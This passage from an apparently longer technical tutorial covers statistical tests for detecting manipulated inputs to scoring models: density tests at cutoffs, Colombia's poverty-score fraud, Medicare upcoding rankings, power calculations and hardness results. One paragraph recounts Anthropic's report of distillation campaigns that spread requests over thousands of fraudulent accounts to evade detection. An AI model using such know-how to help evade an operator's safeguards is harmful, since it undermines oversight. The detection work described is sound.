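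They give an efficient method for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, provided the training inputs follow a known type of distribution with a single peak and thin tails, such as a normal distribution. The method first learns the boundary, then checks whether the new inputs are distributed around it as they would be under that type of distribution. Like MD3, the test can pass despite changes that do not matter for the learned boundary, but here passing guarantees a low error.

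Many approval rules have several requirements, such as a minimum income and a maximum debt. Such a rule is an intersection of halfspaces, the region where several linear conditions all hold. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives a method for such rules when the training data is normally distributed. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of features if the number of conditions and the target accuracy are fixed. As in the earlier result, each condition's boundary must pass through the origin.

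They also proved limits on a broad family of algorithms that use the data only through averages. No such algorithm can be efficient in general if one of the two classes may be extremely rare, even for a single linear condition. With two conditions whose boundaries can lie anywhere, the computation required grows faster than any fixed power of the number of features as the target error shrinks, even if neither class is rare.

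## Detecting the gaming of a scoring rule

The theorems on learning with distribution shift allow for almost any change in the inputs. People who game a score make a narrower range of changes, because they enter false information only when they gain more from it than they lose. Strategic classification, the study of models whose users adapt to them, expresses this condition as a formula that predicts where gaming should appear in the data.

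### Reward and cost

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

$$f(x+a)-c(a;x)$$

where f is the model's score or decision and c is the cost of the change, such as money, effort or the risk of getting caught. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, reviews this research and describes two common kinds of reward. Either every increase in the score pays, or the person cares only about passing a cutoff.

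Suppose the lender approves applicants who state at least 24 months in their job. Approval is worth 600 to an applicant, and each month of exaggeration costs 100. An applicant with 20 months gains 200 by claiming 24. Claiming 23 would cost 300 without winning approval, and claiming 30 would cost 600 more than necessary. An applicant with 15 months tells the truth, because reaching 24 would cost 900. In general, if the reward is γ and each month costs δ, everyone less than γ/δ months short of the cutoff claims exactly 24. Reported tenures therefore shift from just below the cutoff to the cutoff itself.

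If every increase pays, the model predicts differences between submitters instead. Let d be the share of clients for whom a broker reports some attribute, and d* the true share. If the broker's reward equals d and the cost is λ(d − d*)², the best choice satisfies 1 = 2λ(d − d*), so

$$d=d^*+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

A broker with λ = 10 adds five percentage points to the true share, and one with λ = 30 adds 1.7. Submitters with lower costs therefore inflate the share more.

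The first prediction depends on larger lies taking more money or effort. Once a broker has paid for a forged letter from an employer, the letter can state 40 months as easily as 24, so the claims need not stay near the cutoff. Podimata also points out that people seldom know the whole decision rule. Applicants who have to guess the cutoff will overshoot it by different amounts, which spreads out their claims.

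### Counting cases around a cutoff

Suppose 60 recent applicants state a tenure of 21 to 23 months and 140 state 24 to 26 months. If applicants near the cutoff were equally likely to fall on either side, the count above it would follow a binomial distribution with probability ½, and

$$z=\frac{140-60}{\sqrt{140+60}}=5.7$$

The p-value is about 0.000000015. The lender would see these counts if each bin had 100 honest applicants and 40 of those in the lower bin moved up.

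The assumption of equal probabilities is crude, however. If longer tenures are more common than shorter ones near the two-year mark even without gaming, an honest population might average 90 applicants in the lower bin and 110 in the upper one. The simple test at the 5% level would then raise a false alarm almost 30% of the time.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test that allows for such a slope. Economists often estimate the effect of a programme by comparing people just above and just below its eligibility cutoff. This comparison can mislead if people choose their side, so McCrary tests for a jump in the density, the height of a smoothed histogram, at the cutoff:

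1. He draws a histogram with narrow bins, none of which crosses the cutoff.
2. On each side separately, he fits a straight line to the heights of the bins. Bins near the cutoff get the most weight, and those further away than a bandwidth h get none.
3. He reads off the heights $\hat f_-$ and $\hat f_+$ at which the two lines reach the cutoff from below and above.

The estimated jump and its approximate standard error, for n observations, are

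$$\hat\theta=\ln\hat f_+-\ln\hat f_-,\qquad \hat\sigma_\theta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{nh}\cdot\frac{24}{5}\left(\frac{1}{\hat f_+}+\frac{1}{\hat f_-}\right)}$$

If the tenures of the lender's 60 and 140 applicants are spread evenly within each bin and h is three months, then $\hat\theta$ is ln(140/60) = 0.85, the standard error is 0.34, and z is only 2.5. Most of the drop from 5.7 comes from estimating two slopes as well as two heights. A wider bandwidth would use more data and reduce the standard error, but it would also include tenures that gaming hardly affects, and a curved density could then look like a jump.

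The width of the histogram bins matters much less than the bandwidth, as long as the bandwidth is more than about ten times the bin width. McCrary recommends choosing the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide, and he also tries half the automatic value to reduce bias. In his simulations with 1,000 to 50,000 observations, the test raised false alarms about 4% to 7% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%.

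He also applied the test to popular elections to the US House of Representatives and to representatives' votes on bills. The elections showed no significant jump at the threshold for winning, as one would expect when thousands of voters cannot coordinate. The votes on bills showed a strong jump at the point where a bill passes. Representatives can see how their colleagues vote and can trade support on one bill for support on another.

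### A density test without bins

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, estimate the density without a histogram. They start from the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of observations at or below each value. Its slope at any point is the density there. They fit a separate polynomial to the curve on each side of the cutoff and compare the two slopes at the cutoff.

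Their default method chooses the bandwidth suited to a quadratic polynomial, then fits a cubic one. The extra term removes much of the bias from curvature. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, the test without this correction raised false alarms in more than 20% of runs when they used the bandwidth that is theoretically best for estimating the density. With the correction, the rate was about 5%.

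The correction can change the conclusion. For the winning margins in 1,390 US Senate elections, the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.38 and the uncorrected one gives 0.10. A lender that acts on alarms at the 10% level would have investigated these votes only if it had used the uncorrected test.

The correction also reduces the test's power. In the same simulations, when the density above the cutoff was half the density below it, the corrected test detected the difference in about 45% of runs. When the density above was one and a half times the density below, it did so in only about 20%. Cattaneo and colleagues offer a more powerful version for when the operator can assume that the curves on both sides have the same shape apart from the jump. Gaming may violate that assumption because it moves applicants from just below the cutoff to just above it, which changes the shape of the curves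 as well as their height.

Both tests assume a score that can take any value, but the lender records job tenure in whole months. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that conventional tests can perform poorly with such data and proposes a test based on the frequency at the threshold. If frequencies change smoothly from one month to the next, the frequencies at 23 and 25 months indicate roughly how many applicants should state exactly 24. In the simplest case, where the three frequencies lie on a straight line, a third of the applicants who state 23, 24 or 25 months should state 24.

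Rounding is a more awkward problem. Many honest applicants who have been in their job for 22 or 26 months will say "two years", so there may be a crowd at 24 under any scoring model. The lender can deal with this by comparing the jump with the one in its reference sample. Suppose that, before applicants had any reason to care about the cutoff, the two bins held 90 and 110 applications. The jump was then ln(110/90) = 0.20, and it has grown by 0.65. The standard error of the growth is

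$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{110}+\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{140}}=0.21$$

which gives z = 3.1 and a p-value of 0.002. The comparison needs no straight lines, because an ordinary slope affects both periods equally, as does a constant habit of rounding.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia provides a national before-and-after comparison. From 1994, its municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, which scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas up to 2003.

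At first, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply at the cutoff score of 47, with far more just below it than just above, and the drop grew over the following years. Before 1998, estimates of the drop were noisy and not clearly different from zero.

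Camacho and Conover explain the change with a model in which a mayor weighs the votes gained from lowering people's scores against the consequences of getting caught. Knowing the formula made cheating easier. The model also predicts more cheating where an extra vote is worth more. In the six months before an election, the jump was about 0.18 standard deviations larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in political competition. Competition had no such effect in the comparison periods outside the campaign. The jump was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, but that evidence is weaker because each municipality has only one level of monitoring, so the comparison is between different municipalities.

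They checked several other explanations. The formula does not produce a cluster of scores just below 47, since the number of possible combinations of answers changes smoothly around the cutoff. A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but general household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no jump. Interviewers did not turn increasingly to poorer neighbourhoods either. In any case, a broad shift towards poverty would move the whole distribution rather than create a sharp drop at 47.

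To find out how people had cheated, the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so the cheats must usually have changed the answers and not the final score. The researchers also found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods but had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and all had a score of 31.

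A density test at 47 would not detect those 45,000 entries, because their score of 31 is far from the cutoff. Copying a set of qualifying answers takes no more effort if the score is 31 than if it is 46, much as forging a letter takes the same effort whatever tenure it states. An operator that knows its cutoff should therefore also look for repeated answers at scores away from it.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores. Colombia introduced a new census in 2003 and kept its formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for the cutoff, but the researchers cite a study that found individuals manipulated the new census too.

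### Gaming without crowding, and crowding without gaming

A density test measures only the net movement across the cutoff. McCrary illustrates this with teachers who grade an exam that decides which pupils must attend summer school. Suppose the teachers know that summer school would help half of the pupils and harm the other half. They fail some pupils who had just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass the same number who had just failed but would be harmed by it. The density then has no jump at the cutoff, even though the scores are heavily manipulated.

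The same could happen to the lender. One broker might raise 40 applicants' tenures above the cutoff while another lowers 40 below it, to steer those clients towards a more expensive loan for people the lender has declined. If each bin had 100 honest applicants, both counts would stay at 100. The changes cancel out in the pooled data, but testing each broker separately would reveal them. The density test on its own requires the assumption that people move in only one direction, which McCrary calls monotonic manipulation. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, likewise find that the test can detect harmful manipulation only under an auxiliary assumption.

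Imperfect control over the score can also prevent a jump. A student can study to raise an exam result but usually cannot aim for exactly one mark above the threshold, so such efforts shift the distribution gradually. This is mostly harmless for the economists, because chance still decides who lands just above or just below the cutoff. It is a bigger problem for a lender, because many applicants may have inflated their scores without bunching just above the cutoff.

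Conversely, people can crowd at a cutoff without lying. McCrary simulated a training programme for people whose earnings fall below a limit. Some who would normally earn slightly more choose to work part-time for a while to qualify. Among 50,000 simulated workers, this produced a clear jump at the limit, although every reported income was true. A loan applicant with 22 months in the job might similarly wait two months before applying, to reach a 24-month cutoff.

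Whether this counts as gaming depends on what it does to repayment. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a model f causes as

$$I(f)=E[Y\text{ after people adapt to }f]-E[Y]$$

where Y is the outcome the model should predict. If I(f) is positive, the model encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Waiting two months is honest, but if it hardly affects the chance of repayment, it is closer to gaming by this definition. Paying off card debt, by contrast, can be a real improvement and still cause a crowd at a debt limit.

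The lender cannot calculate I(f) from the crowd, because it needs to know what causes people to repay. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a model that encourages improvement is, in general, at least as hard as working out such causal relationships. Removing features that have no effect on repayment is not enough. A record of paying bills on time might not itself make anyone a better borrower, but rewarding it can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to build that record is to bring one's finances under control.

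A broker can also create a jump by choosing which applications to send. The House votes show a similar selection, since leaders tend to bring bills to a vote when they expect them to pass narrowly. If brokers held back 40 of 100 clients who would have fallen just short, the lender would see 60 applications below the cutoff and 100 above it, and z would be 3.2 even though nobody had made a false statement.

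Checking payslips for a random sample of applications from both sides of the cutoff can help separate these explanations. Exaggeration would produce false tenures concentrated just above 24 months, whereas waiting and selective submission would not.

### Comparing submitters on the same cases

A cutoff test does not help when every increase in a score brings a reward. For example, the US government pays private health insurers in Medicare, which covers people aged 65 and over, based on the diagnoses they report for their members. Reporting unjustified diagnoses, known as upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, according to figures cited in *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024).

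They assume that insurers choose their reporting rates by weighing reward against cost, as in the formula with λ above. They call λ the gaming deterrence parameter and aim to find the insurers with the lowest values. The government sees how often each insurer reports a diagnosis but not how many members really have the condition, so it cannot calculate λ. At best it can calculate a lower bound by assuming that every reported diagnosis is false. With the reward and cost functions used above, the bound is 1/(2d), where d is the reported rate.

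Chang and colleagues use two insurers to show why ranking by this bound can go wrong. The last two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| Members who have the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Members reported as having it | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for insurer 1's members | 10% | 6.7% |
| Rate it would report for insurer 2's members | 17% | 13.7% |

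Insurer 1 doubles its true rate, but the bound makes insurer 2 look worse because its members are sicker. If both insurers reported on the same members, insurer 1's reported rate would be 3.3 percentage points higher in either group. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the submitter with the lower λ reports the higher rate for any given group of people. Comparing submitters on the same cases therefore ranks them correctly without revealing their λ values.

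In reality each member belongs to only one insurer, so someone has to estimate what the other would have reported. The lender could do this for its brokers by training a model to predict whether an application states at least 24 months, given the broker and the client's other characteristics. It would then run the model twice on the first broker's clients, entering a different one of the two brokers each time, and take the difference between the average predictions. It would do the same with the second broker's clients, average the two differences, and use the result to sort the brokers.

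A simple case needs no machine learning. Suppose age is the only other characteristic that matters.

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients under 30 | 80% | 20% |
| Under-30s who state at least 24 months | 40% | 30% |
| Older clients who state at least 24 months | 75% | 70% |
| All clients who state at least 24 months | 47% | 62% |

Broker B has the higher overall rate because it has more older clients. With A's mix of clients, B's rates would give an overall rate of 38%, nine points below A's. With B's mix, A's rates would give 68%, six points above B's. The difference averages 7.5 points, so A would be audited first.

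The ranking assumes that all submitters face the same reward and cost functions apart from λ. It also requires the context-aware test's overlap condition, so both brokers need clients in each age group. Estimation errors can reorder brokers whose true rates are close. If A and B had only 50 clients each, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be about ten points, larger than the difference itself.

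### Evidence for the ranking

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew who gamed most. Each dataset had 20 submitters with 500 cases each. The submitters most willing to game tended to have the cases with the lowest true rates, like insurer 1 in the example. The researchers then measured how many of the five worst submitters an auditor would find by following each ranking.

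With seven audits, the best method found on average 86% of the five worst submitters, or about 4.3 of them. It used one prediction model for all submitters and gave extra weight to cases that were unusual for their submitter, to make the submitters' cases more alike. Nearest-neighbour anomaly detection, which looks for cases far from similar ones, found 52%. Choosing seven submitters at random would find 35%. Anomaly detection can miss false diagnoses because they need not look unusual, especially if many submitters report the same one.

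These results come from simulations with large differences between the submitters' cases. Chang and colleagues scored each method by the share of the worst five submitters it found, averaged over all numbers of audits. Without systematic differences between the cases, the weighted method had no advantage over anomaly detection, scoring 0.61 against 0.65. Another causal method, a neural network called DragonNet, scored 0.76. With the largest differences, ranking by raw reported rates scored only 0.30, compared with 0.47 for a random order. An auditor who investigated the submitters with the highest rates would then mostly visit those with the sickest patients.

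A test on real Medicare data supports the method much less strongly than the simulations, which were designed to satisfy its assumptions. Chang and colleagues used demographic information and diagnoses from 2018 to predict diabetes diagnoses in 2019 for 37,893 people. They treated each US state as one submitter, ranked the states, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about their healthcare systems. The strongest positive correlation (0.294, p = 0.036) was with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers run for profit. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding.

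This pattern is suggestive, but 104 comparisons would produce two or three positive correlations with p-values below 0.05 by chance, and this study found one. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0005. The four for-profit measures are probably correlated across states, so they do not provide four independent confirmations. A state also contains many doctors and hospitals with different incentives, so it is a poor stand-in for a single submitter that weighs benefits against drawbacks.

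Using 2018 diagnoses as background information is also a problem, because Chang and colleagues assume that this information is true, and providers who upcode probably do so every year. Their patients would then look sicker in 2018, and the method would accept more diabetes diagnoses in 2019 as justified. The lender should therefore use verified facts where possible, both when it adjusts its comparison of brokers and when it chooses a context variable.

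### Could the clients explain the difference?

The most important assumption is that no unmeasured difference between the submitters' cases explains the gap in their reports. Chang and colleagues call it statistically unverifiable, but the lender can still calculate how large such a difference would have to be to explain the gap.

Suppose the lender does not record whether clients work in the public sector, where people tend to keep their jobs longer. If public-sector clients are 30 percentage points more likely than others of the same age to have at least 24 months in the job, the public-sector share of A's clients would have to be 25 points higher than that of B's to explain the 7.5-point gap, since 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. That difference seems large unless A specialises in teachers or nurses, which the lender could easily find out.

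Three other checks could count against the assumption:

- The lender can compare the brokers on something they cannot alter, such as the age of a client's oldest account in the credit register. If A's clients also have older accounts than B's clients of the same age, the two groups probably differ in ways the lender has not recorded.
- It can look at the gap before job tenure affected the score. A gap of seven points at that time would suggest different clients, whereas a gap of one point would suggest that A responded to the score.
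- It can assign some applicants from its website to brokers at random. The brokers would then receive comparable clients apart from chance differences, although a broker who knew about the experiment might behave better during it.

The first two checks can expose a bad comparison, but they cannot prove that gaming caused a gap. Random assignment comes closer to proof, but a gap can still have an innocent cause. A careful broker may ask clients to look up their contracts and discover that they started earlier than they remembered. An insurer that provides better care may find more real cases of diabetes. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such differences in quality.

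A ranking also puts someone first even if everyone is honest, and it cannot show whether all the submitters inflate by the same amount. The lender can therefore use it to decide whom to audit, but not as proof of guilt. Chang and colleagues warn that such rankings could lend weight to false accusations, especially against people with little means to respond. They recommend running the ranking alongside existing audits for a time without acting on it. The lender could then see whether A's documents contain more false tenures than those of lower-ranked brokers.

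### One submitter behind many accounts

Submitters can avoid these comparisons by hiding who they are. The coached broker's 500 clients gave a z of 3.65, but if the broker had spread them evenly over ten accounts, each account would have given a z of about 1.15, too low to stand out. Pooling the ten accounts would restore the original result.

Operators of language models face this problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and accuses them of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through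 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

The campaigns aimed to collect answers, not to raise a score, but they hid their scale the same way the broker with ten accounts did. Many of the requests looked harmless on their own. One typical example asked for careful data analysis with clear reasoning, which an ordinary customer might also want. When Anthropic looked at groups of coordinated accounts, it found huge numbers of near-identical requests concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training another model. One network, which controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once, further diluted the pattern by mixing such requests with those of unrelated customers.

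This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors' conduct. The company expresses high confidence in its attributions but gives no error rate for its detection methods. Repetition alone would be weak evidence, because a large company's staff may use the same template for legitimate work. In Colombia, the repeated answers were more convincing because they came from different households whose circumstances should have differed, and nearly all of them led to a qualifying score.

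How the operator forms the groups also affects the statistics. A lender that groups accounts because their applications report unusually many tenures just above 24 months cannot use the same applications to test for that excess. It must either test on separate data, as in the search for affected subgroups, or group the accounts by other information.

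## How small a manipulation can be detected

Testing on separate data, or one broker at a time, leaves fewer applications for each test, so a change must be larger for the lender to expect to find it. When a test compares two shares, the lender can calculate the smallest change it can expect to find in advance.

### How many applications a test needs

The coached broker supplies 5% of all applications, and the share of the broker's clients who say they have been in their job for two to three years rises from 20% to 30%. Suppose the lender compares two windows with equal numbers of applications, uses a two-sided z-test at the 5% level, and wants 80% power.

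Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true shares in the two windows, $\bar p$ their average, and n the number of clients in each window. If nothing has changed, the difference between the observed shares has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, and the lender raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 of these. If the shares have changed, the observed difference varies around $p_1-p_0$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{(p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1))/n}$. It exceeds the alarm threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.84 of these standard errors below $p_1-p_0$. Solving for n gives

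$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is 293 clients. The broker's clients make up 5% of applications, so the lender needs about 5,900 applications per window. An aggregate test has to detect a rise from 20% to 20.5%, which takes about 101,000 applications. If the lender does not know which broker to suspect and tests 1,000 groups with a Bonferroni correction, 4.06 replaces 1.96 in the formula and the lender needs about 18,000 applications.

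| Broker's share of applications | Change among the clients | Broker's clients only | Search of 1,000 groups | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% to 30% | 5,900 | 18,000 | 101,000 |
| 5% | 20% to 25% | 22,000 | 67,000 | 404,000 |
| 1% | 20% to 30% | 29,000 | 90,000 | 2,500,000 |

The formula simplifies when the change is small. If $w$ is the group's share of applications and $\delta$ is the change within the group, a test on that group needs about $15.7\,p(1-p)/(w\delta^2)$ applications per window, and the aggregate test needs about $15.7\,p(1-p)/(w^2\delta^2)$. Halving the change quadruples both numbers. Halving the group's share doubles the number for the group test and quadruples it for the aggregate test.

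The number of applications the search needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 1,000 groups to the 192,099 that DriftInspector monitored in the Adult data would raise it from 18,000 to about 27,000. For large groups, however, the aggregate test needs fewer applications than the search. If the broker supplied half of all applications, the aggregate test would need about 1,100 per window and the search about 1,800. With 1,000 groups, the two methods need the same number when the affected group makes up about 30% of applications.

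A lender with 1,000 applications a month would need half a year to collect 5,900, a year and a half for 18,000, and more than eight years for 101,000. If it already has 5,000 reference applications, about 250 come from the broker's clients, as do about 50 of 1,000 deployment applications. With these samples, the share would have to rise from 20% to about 39% for the lender to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even an unlimited reference sample would only reduce that to about 37%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 new clients.

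All these numbers hold only if applications are independent. If clients arrive in batches of m and the answers within a batch have correlation ρ, the lender needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many applications. For batches of 20 colleagues and a correlation of only 0.05, it needs nearly twice as many.

### A few altered inputs among many

Some manipulated inputs don't share a recorded group. For example, a few applicants among thousands might each inflate their income, but have different brokers and occupations. The lender could score each application by how many standard deviations the stated income is above the income predicted from the other features. Suppose honest scores follow a standard normal distribution and an alteration raises a score by μ.

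If a fraction ε of n scores is altered, raising those scores by μ on average, the overall average rises by εμ, which is $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\mu$ standard errors. With 10,000 applications, 40 alterations and μ = 2.1, the rise is 0.84 standard errors, too little to notice. Counting extreme scores works better. About 13 scores would exceed 3 if all applications were honest, and about 21 would with the alterations, a rise of two standard errors.

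The statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out in 2004 how far such methods can go, building on earlier results by Yuri Ingster. They express the fraction and the shift in terms of n:

$$\varepsilon=n^{-\beta},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{2r\ln n}$$

A larger β means fewer altered inputs, and a larger r means a bigger shift. The detection boundary is

$$\rho(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12 & \text{for } \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{for } \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

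If r is above ρ(β), there is a test whose rates of false alarms and missed manipulations both approach zero as n grows. If r is below it, every test eventually does no better than guessing.

With 10,000 inputs and β = 0.6, the altered fraction is 0.4%, or 40 inputs. The boundary is then ρ = 0.1, which corresponds to a shift of $\sqrt{0.2\ln 10{,}000}$ = 1.36 standard deviations. With only five altered inputs, the shift at the boundary would be about 2.5 standard deviations. If more than about $\sqrt n$ = 100 inputs were altered, the average would become a useful statistic again.

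The boundary applies to very large samples and understates the shift needed with 10,000 inputs. At a shift of 1.36, even an ideal test given the true ε and μ would detect the alterations less than a quarter of the time at the 5% significance level. Detecting them 80% of the time would require a shift of a little over two standard deviations.

Near the boundary, the lender may be able to tell that somebody has altered applications, but not which ones. An investigator who examined every application scoring 1.36 or more would find only about 20 of the 40 altered ones, among almost 900 honest ones.

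Donoho and Jin also showed that a statistic called higher criticism reaches this boundary without knowing ε or μ. The lender converts each score to a p-value, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and computes

$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_i\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\big(i/n-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

where the maximum usually covers only the smaller half of the p-values. The statistic is large when there are more small p-values than chance would produce, whatever cutoff shows this best. It requires accurate p-values in the tails. Honest incomes rarely follow a normal distribution that far out, and ranking new scores against 5,000 reference scores cannot give a p-value below 1/5,001.

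### The hardness theorem

So far we have assumed that the lender knows how honest incomes are distributed given the rest of the application. Usually it has to estimate this distribution from the same data. If the context is continuous, such as the requested amount, a test that is valid for every continuous distribution then has no useful power, as mentioned earlier.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved the original version, which concerns tests of whether two variables are independent once a third is known. This covers the lender's problem. If Z is the sample label, then "X and Z are independent given C" means the same as "the distribution of X given C is the same in both samples". Let $H_0$ be the set of all distributions with a continuous context for which this holds, and $H_1$ the set of those for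 which it does not. The theorem is that

$$\sup_{P\in H_0}P(\text{reject})\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{reject})\le\alpha\ \text{ for every }P\in H_1$$

This holds for every sample size, and also if the lender knows that all values lie within fixed limits.

Shah and Peters assume that each observation's sample label is random, but a lender that compares 5,000 applications with 1,000 has fixed those numbers beforehand. Lee and colleagues' two-sample version covers this case. They use the fact that a random number of deployment applications would nearly always be close to its expected value, so fixing the number makes the problem no easier.

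Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof for tests that must be valid for every distribution, discrete ones included. Suppose a broker is manipulating incomes, and imagine a list of M applications drawn from the manipulated distribution, each with its features, requested amount and sample label. Because the amount is continuous, no two applications on the list have the same amount. Now consider a new distribution that picks applications at random from this list:

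1. Under the new distribution, the amount identifies the application, so it determines both the features and the label. Once the amount is known, nothing is left to vary, and the null hypothesis holds trivially.
2. A valid test must therefore reject with probability at most α when its data come from the list.
3. A sample of n applications from a very long list looks like a sample from the original distribution unless it contains the same entry twice. The probability of that is at most n(n − 1)/(2M).
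4. The test's power against the manipulation is therefore at most α + n(n − 1)/(2M), and M can be as large as one likes.

With 6,000 applications and a list of ten billion, the last term is 0.0018, so power cannot exceed 5.2% at the 5% level.

The original proof by Shah and Peters requires the test to be valid only for continuous distributions. It works by hiding the information about one variable far down in the digits of the context. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two variables that each equal random noise plus the thirtieth decimal digit of the context. The two variables look strongly related and the context looks irrelevant to both, but someone who knew the context to thirty decimals could explain the whole relationship.

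The theorem holds because the test must tolerate every possible list of applications, and samples from a list chosen at random look just like manipulated data. It does not require every manipulated distribution to have an innocent distribution very close to it. Shah and Peters show that some manipulated distributions are a fixed distance from all innocent ones. In the resampling proof, any particular list also differs greatly from the manipulated distribution, since it contains only finitely many applications.

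### Assumptions that restore power

Useful tests are still possible under the theorem, but the lender has to rule out some innocent explanations in advance, and its false-alarm rate is only as reliable as its reasons for ruling them out.

If the context is discrete, such as an occupation or a broker, many applications share each value, so the lender can use the within-group shuffle described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any sample size and any test statistic. The method assumes that applications are independent and that those in the same group are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Its power depends on having enough applications to swap within groups. If the lender treats every exact loan amount as a separate group, most groups have one member, so the test stays valid but almost never rejects.

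**Smoothness.** The lender can sort loan amounts into narrow bands and shuffle within those. Applications in the same band now have slightly different amounts, so the lender must assume that the distribution of incomes changes only gradually with the amount. If the Hellinger distance between the distributions, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, grows by at most L per unit of the amount, and no band is wider than h, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by

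$$\alpha+Lh\sqrt{2n}$$

Suppose amounts range up to 50,000 and the distance grows by at most 0.01 for every 1,000. With 6,000 applications, the bands could be at most about 9 wide to keep the extra false alarms below one percentage point, which would make almost 5,500 bands with about one application in each. The bound covers the worst possible test statistic, so wider bands will often cause fewer extra false alarms than the bound allows, but the lender would no longer have a guarantee that the increase stays below one percentage point.

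Regression offers another way to use smoothness. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. To apply it, the lender predicts each stated income $x_i$ from the context $c_i$, and separately predicts the label $z_i$, which is 1 for deployment and 0 for reference. It multiplies the two prediction errors:

$$R_i=\big(x_i-\hat f(c_i)\big)\big(z_i-\hat g(c_i)\big)$$

If recent applicants state higher incomes than their context predicts, the average of the $R_i$ is positive. Dividing this average by its standard error gives a statistic that roughly follows a standard normal distribution when nothing has changed. This mainly requires the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true averages to shrink faster than 1/n. With 6,000 applications and incomes scaled to a variance of 1, the product should be well below 0.00017, so each error should be well below 0.013.

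Some tests of this type can raise too many false alarms if the lender applies them directly to samples of fixed size. Lee and colleagues therefore draw the number of deployment applications at random and discard those left over. With 5,000 and 1,000 applications and the setting from their experiments, the lender would discard about 330 of the 6,000.

Lee and colleagues also reduce the conditional problem to a comparison of two samples. Let the density ratio r(c) be the density of context c in the deployment sample divided by its density in the reference sample. If the distribution of inputs given the context has not changed, weighting each reference application by r(c) makes the joint distribution of inputs and context the same in both samples. In the earlier example, the self-employed rose from 20% to 40% of applicants, so each self-employed reference applicant gets a weight of 2 and each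 employee 0.75. The weighted share with incomes above 40,000 is 0.8 × 0.75 × 35% + 0.2 × 2 × 10% = 25%, the same as in the deployment sample.

The lender would know the ratio if it had chosen the contexts, for instance by deciding how many applications to examine in each range of amounts. Otherwise it must estimate the ratio, normally with a classifier. The proofs require that the estimate improves fast enough as data accumulate and that extreme ratios are not too common. Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data to estimate the ratio and 20% for the comparison, accepting some loss of power to reduce false alarms.

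Lee and colleagues tested these methods with ten context variables, 500 runs per setting and a significance level of 5%. In one experiment, the outcome depended linearly on the context, and the change was a constant added to the outcome in one sample. The table gives the percentage of runs with an alarm at a sample size of 2,000. In the unbounded setting, the ratio can become arbitrarily large for unusual contexts. In the bounded setting, they cut off the range of the context variables to prevent this.

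| Test | Unbounded: no change, change | Bounded: no change, change |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with estimated ratio | 7.0%, 9.4% | 6.2%, 100% |
| Classifier with estimated ratio | 2.4%, 8.8% | 6.4%, 99.0% |
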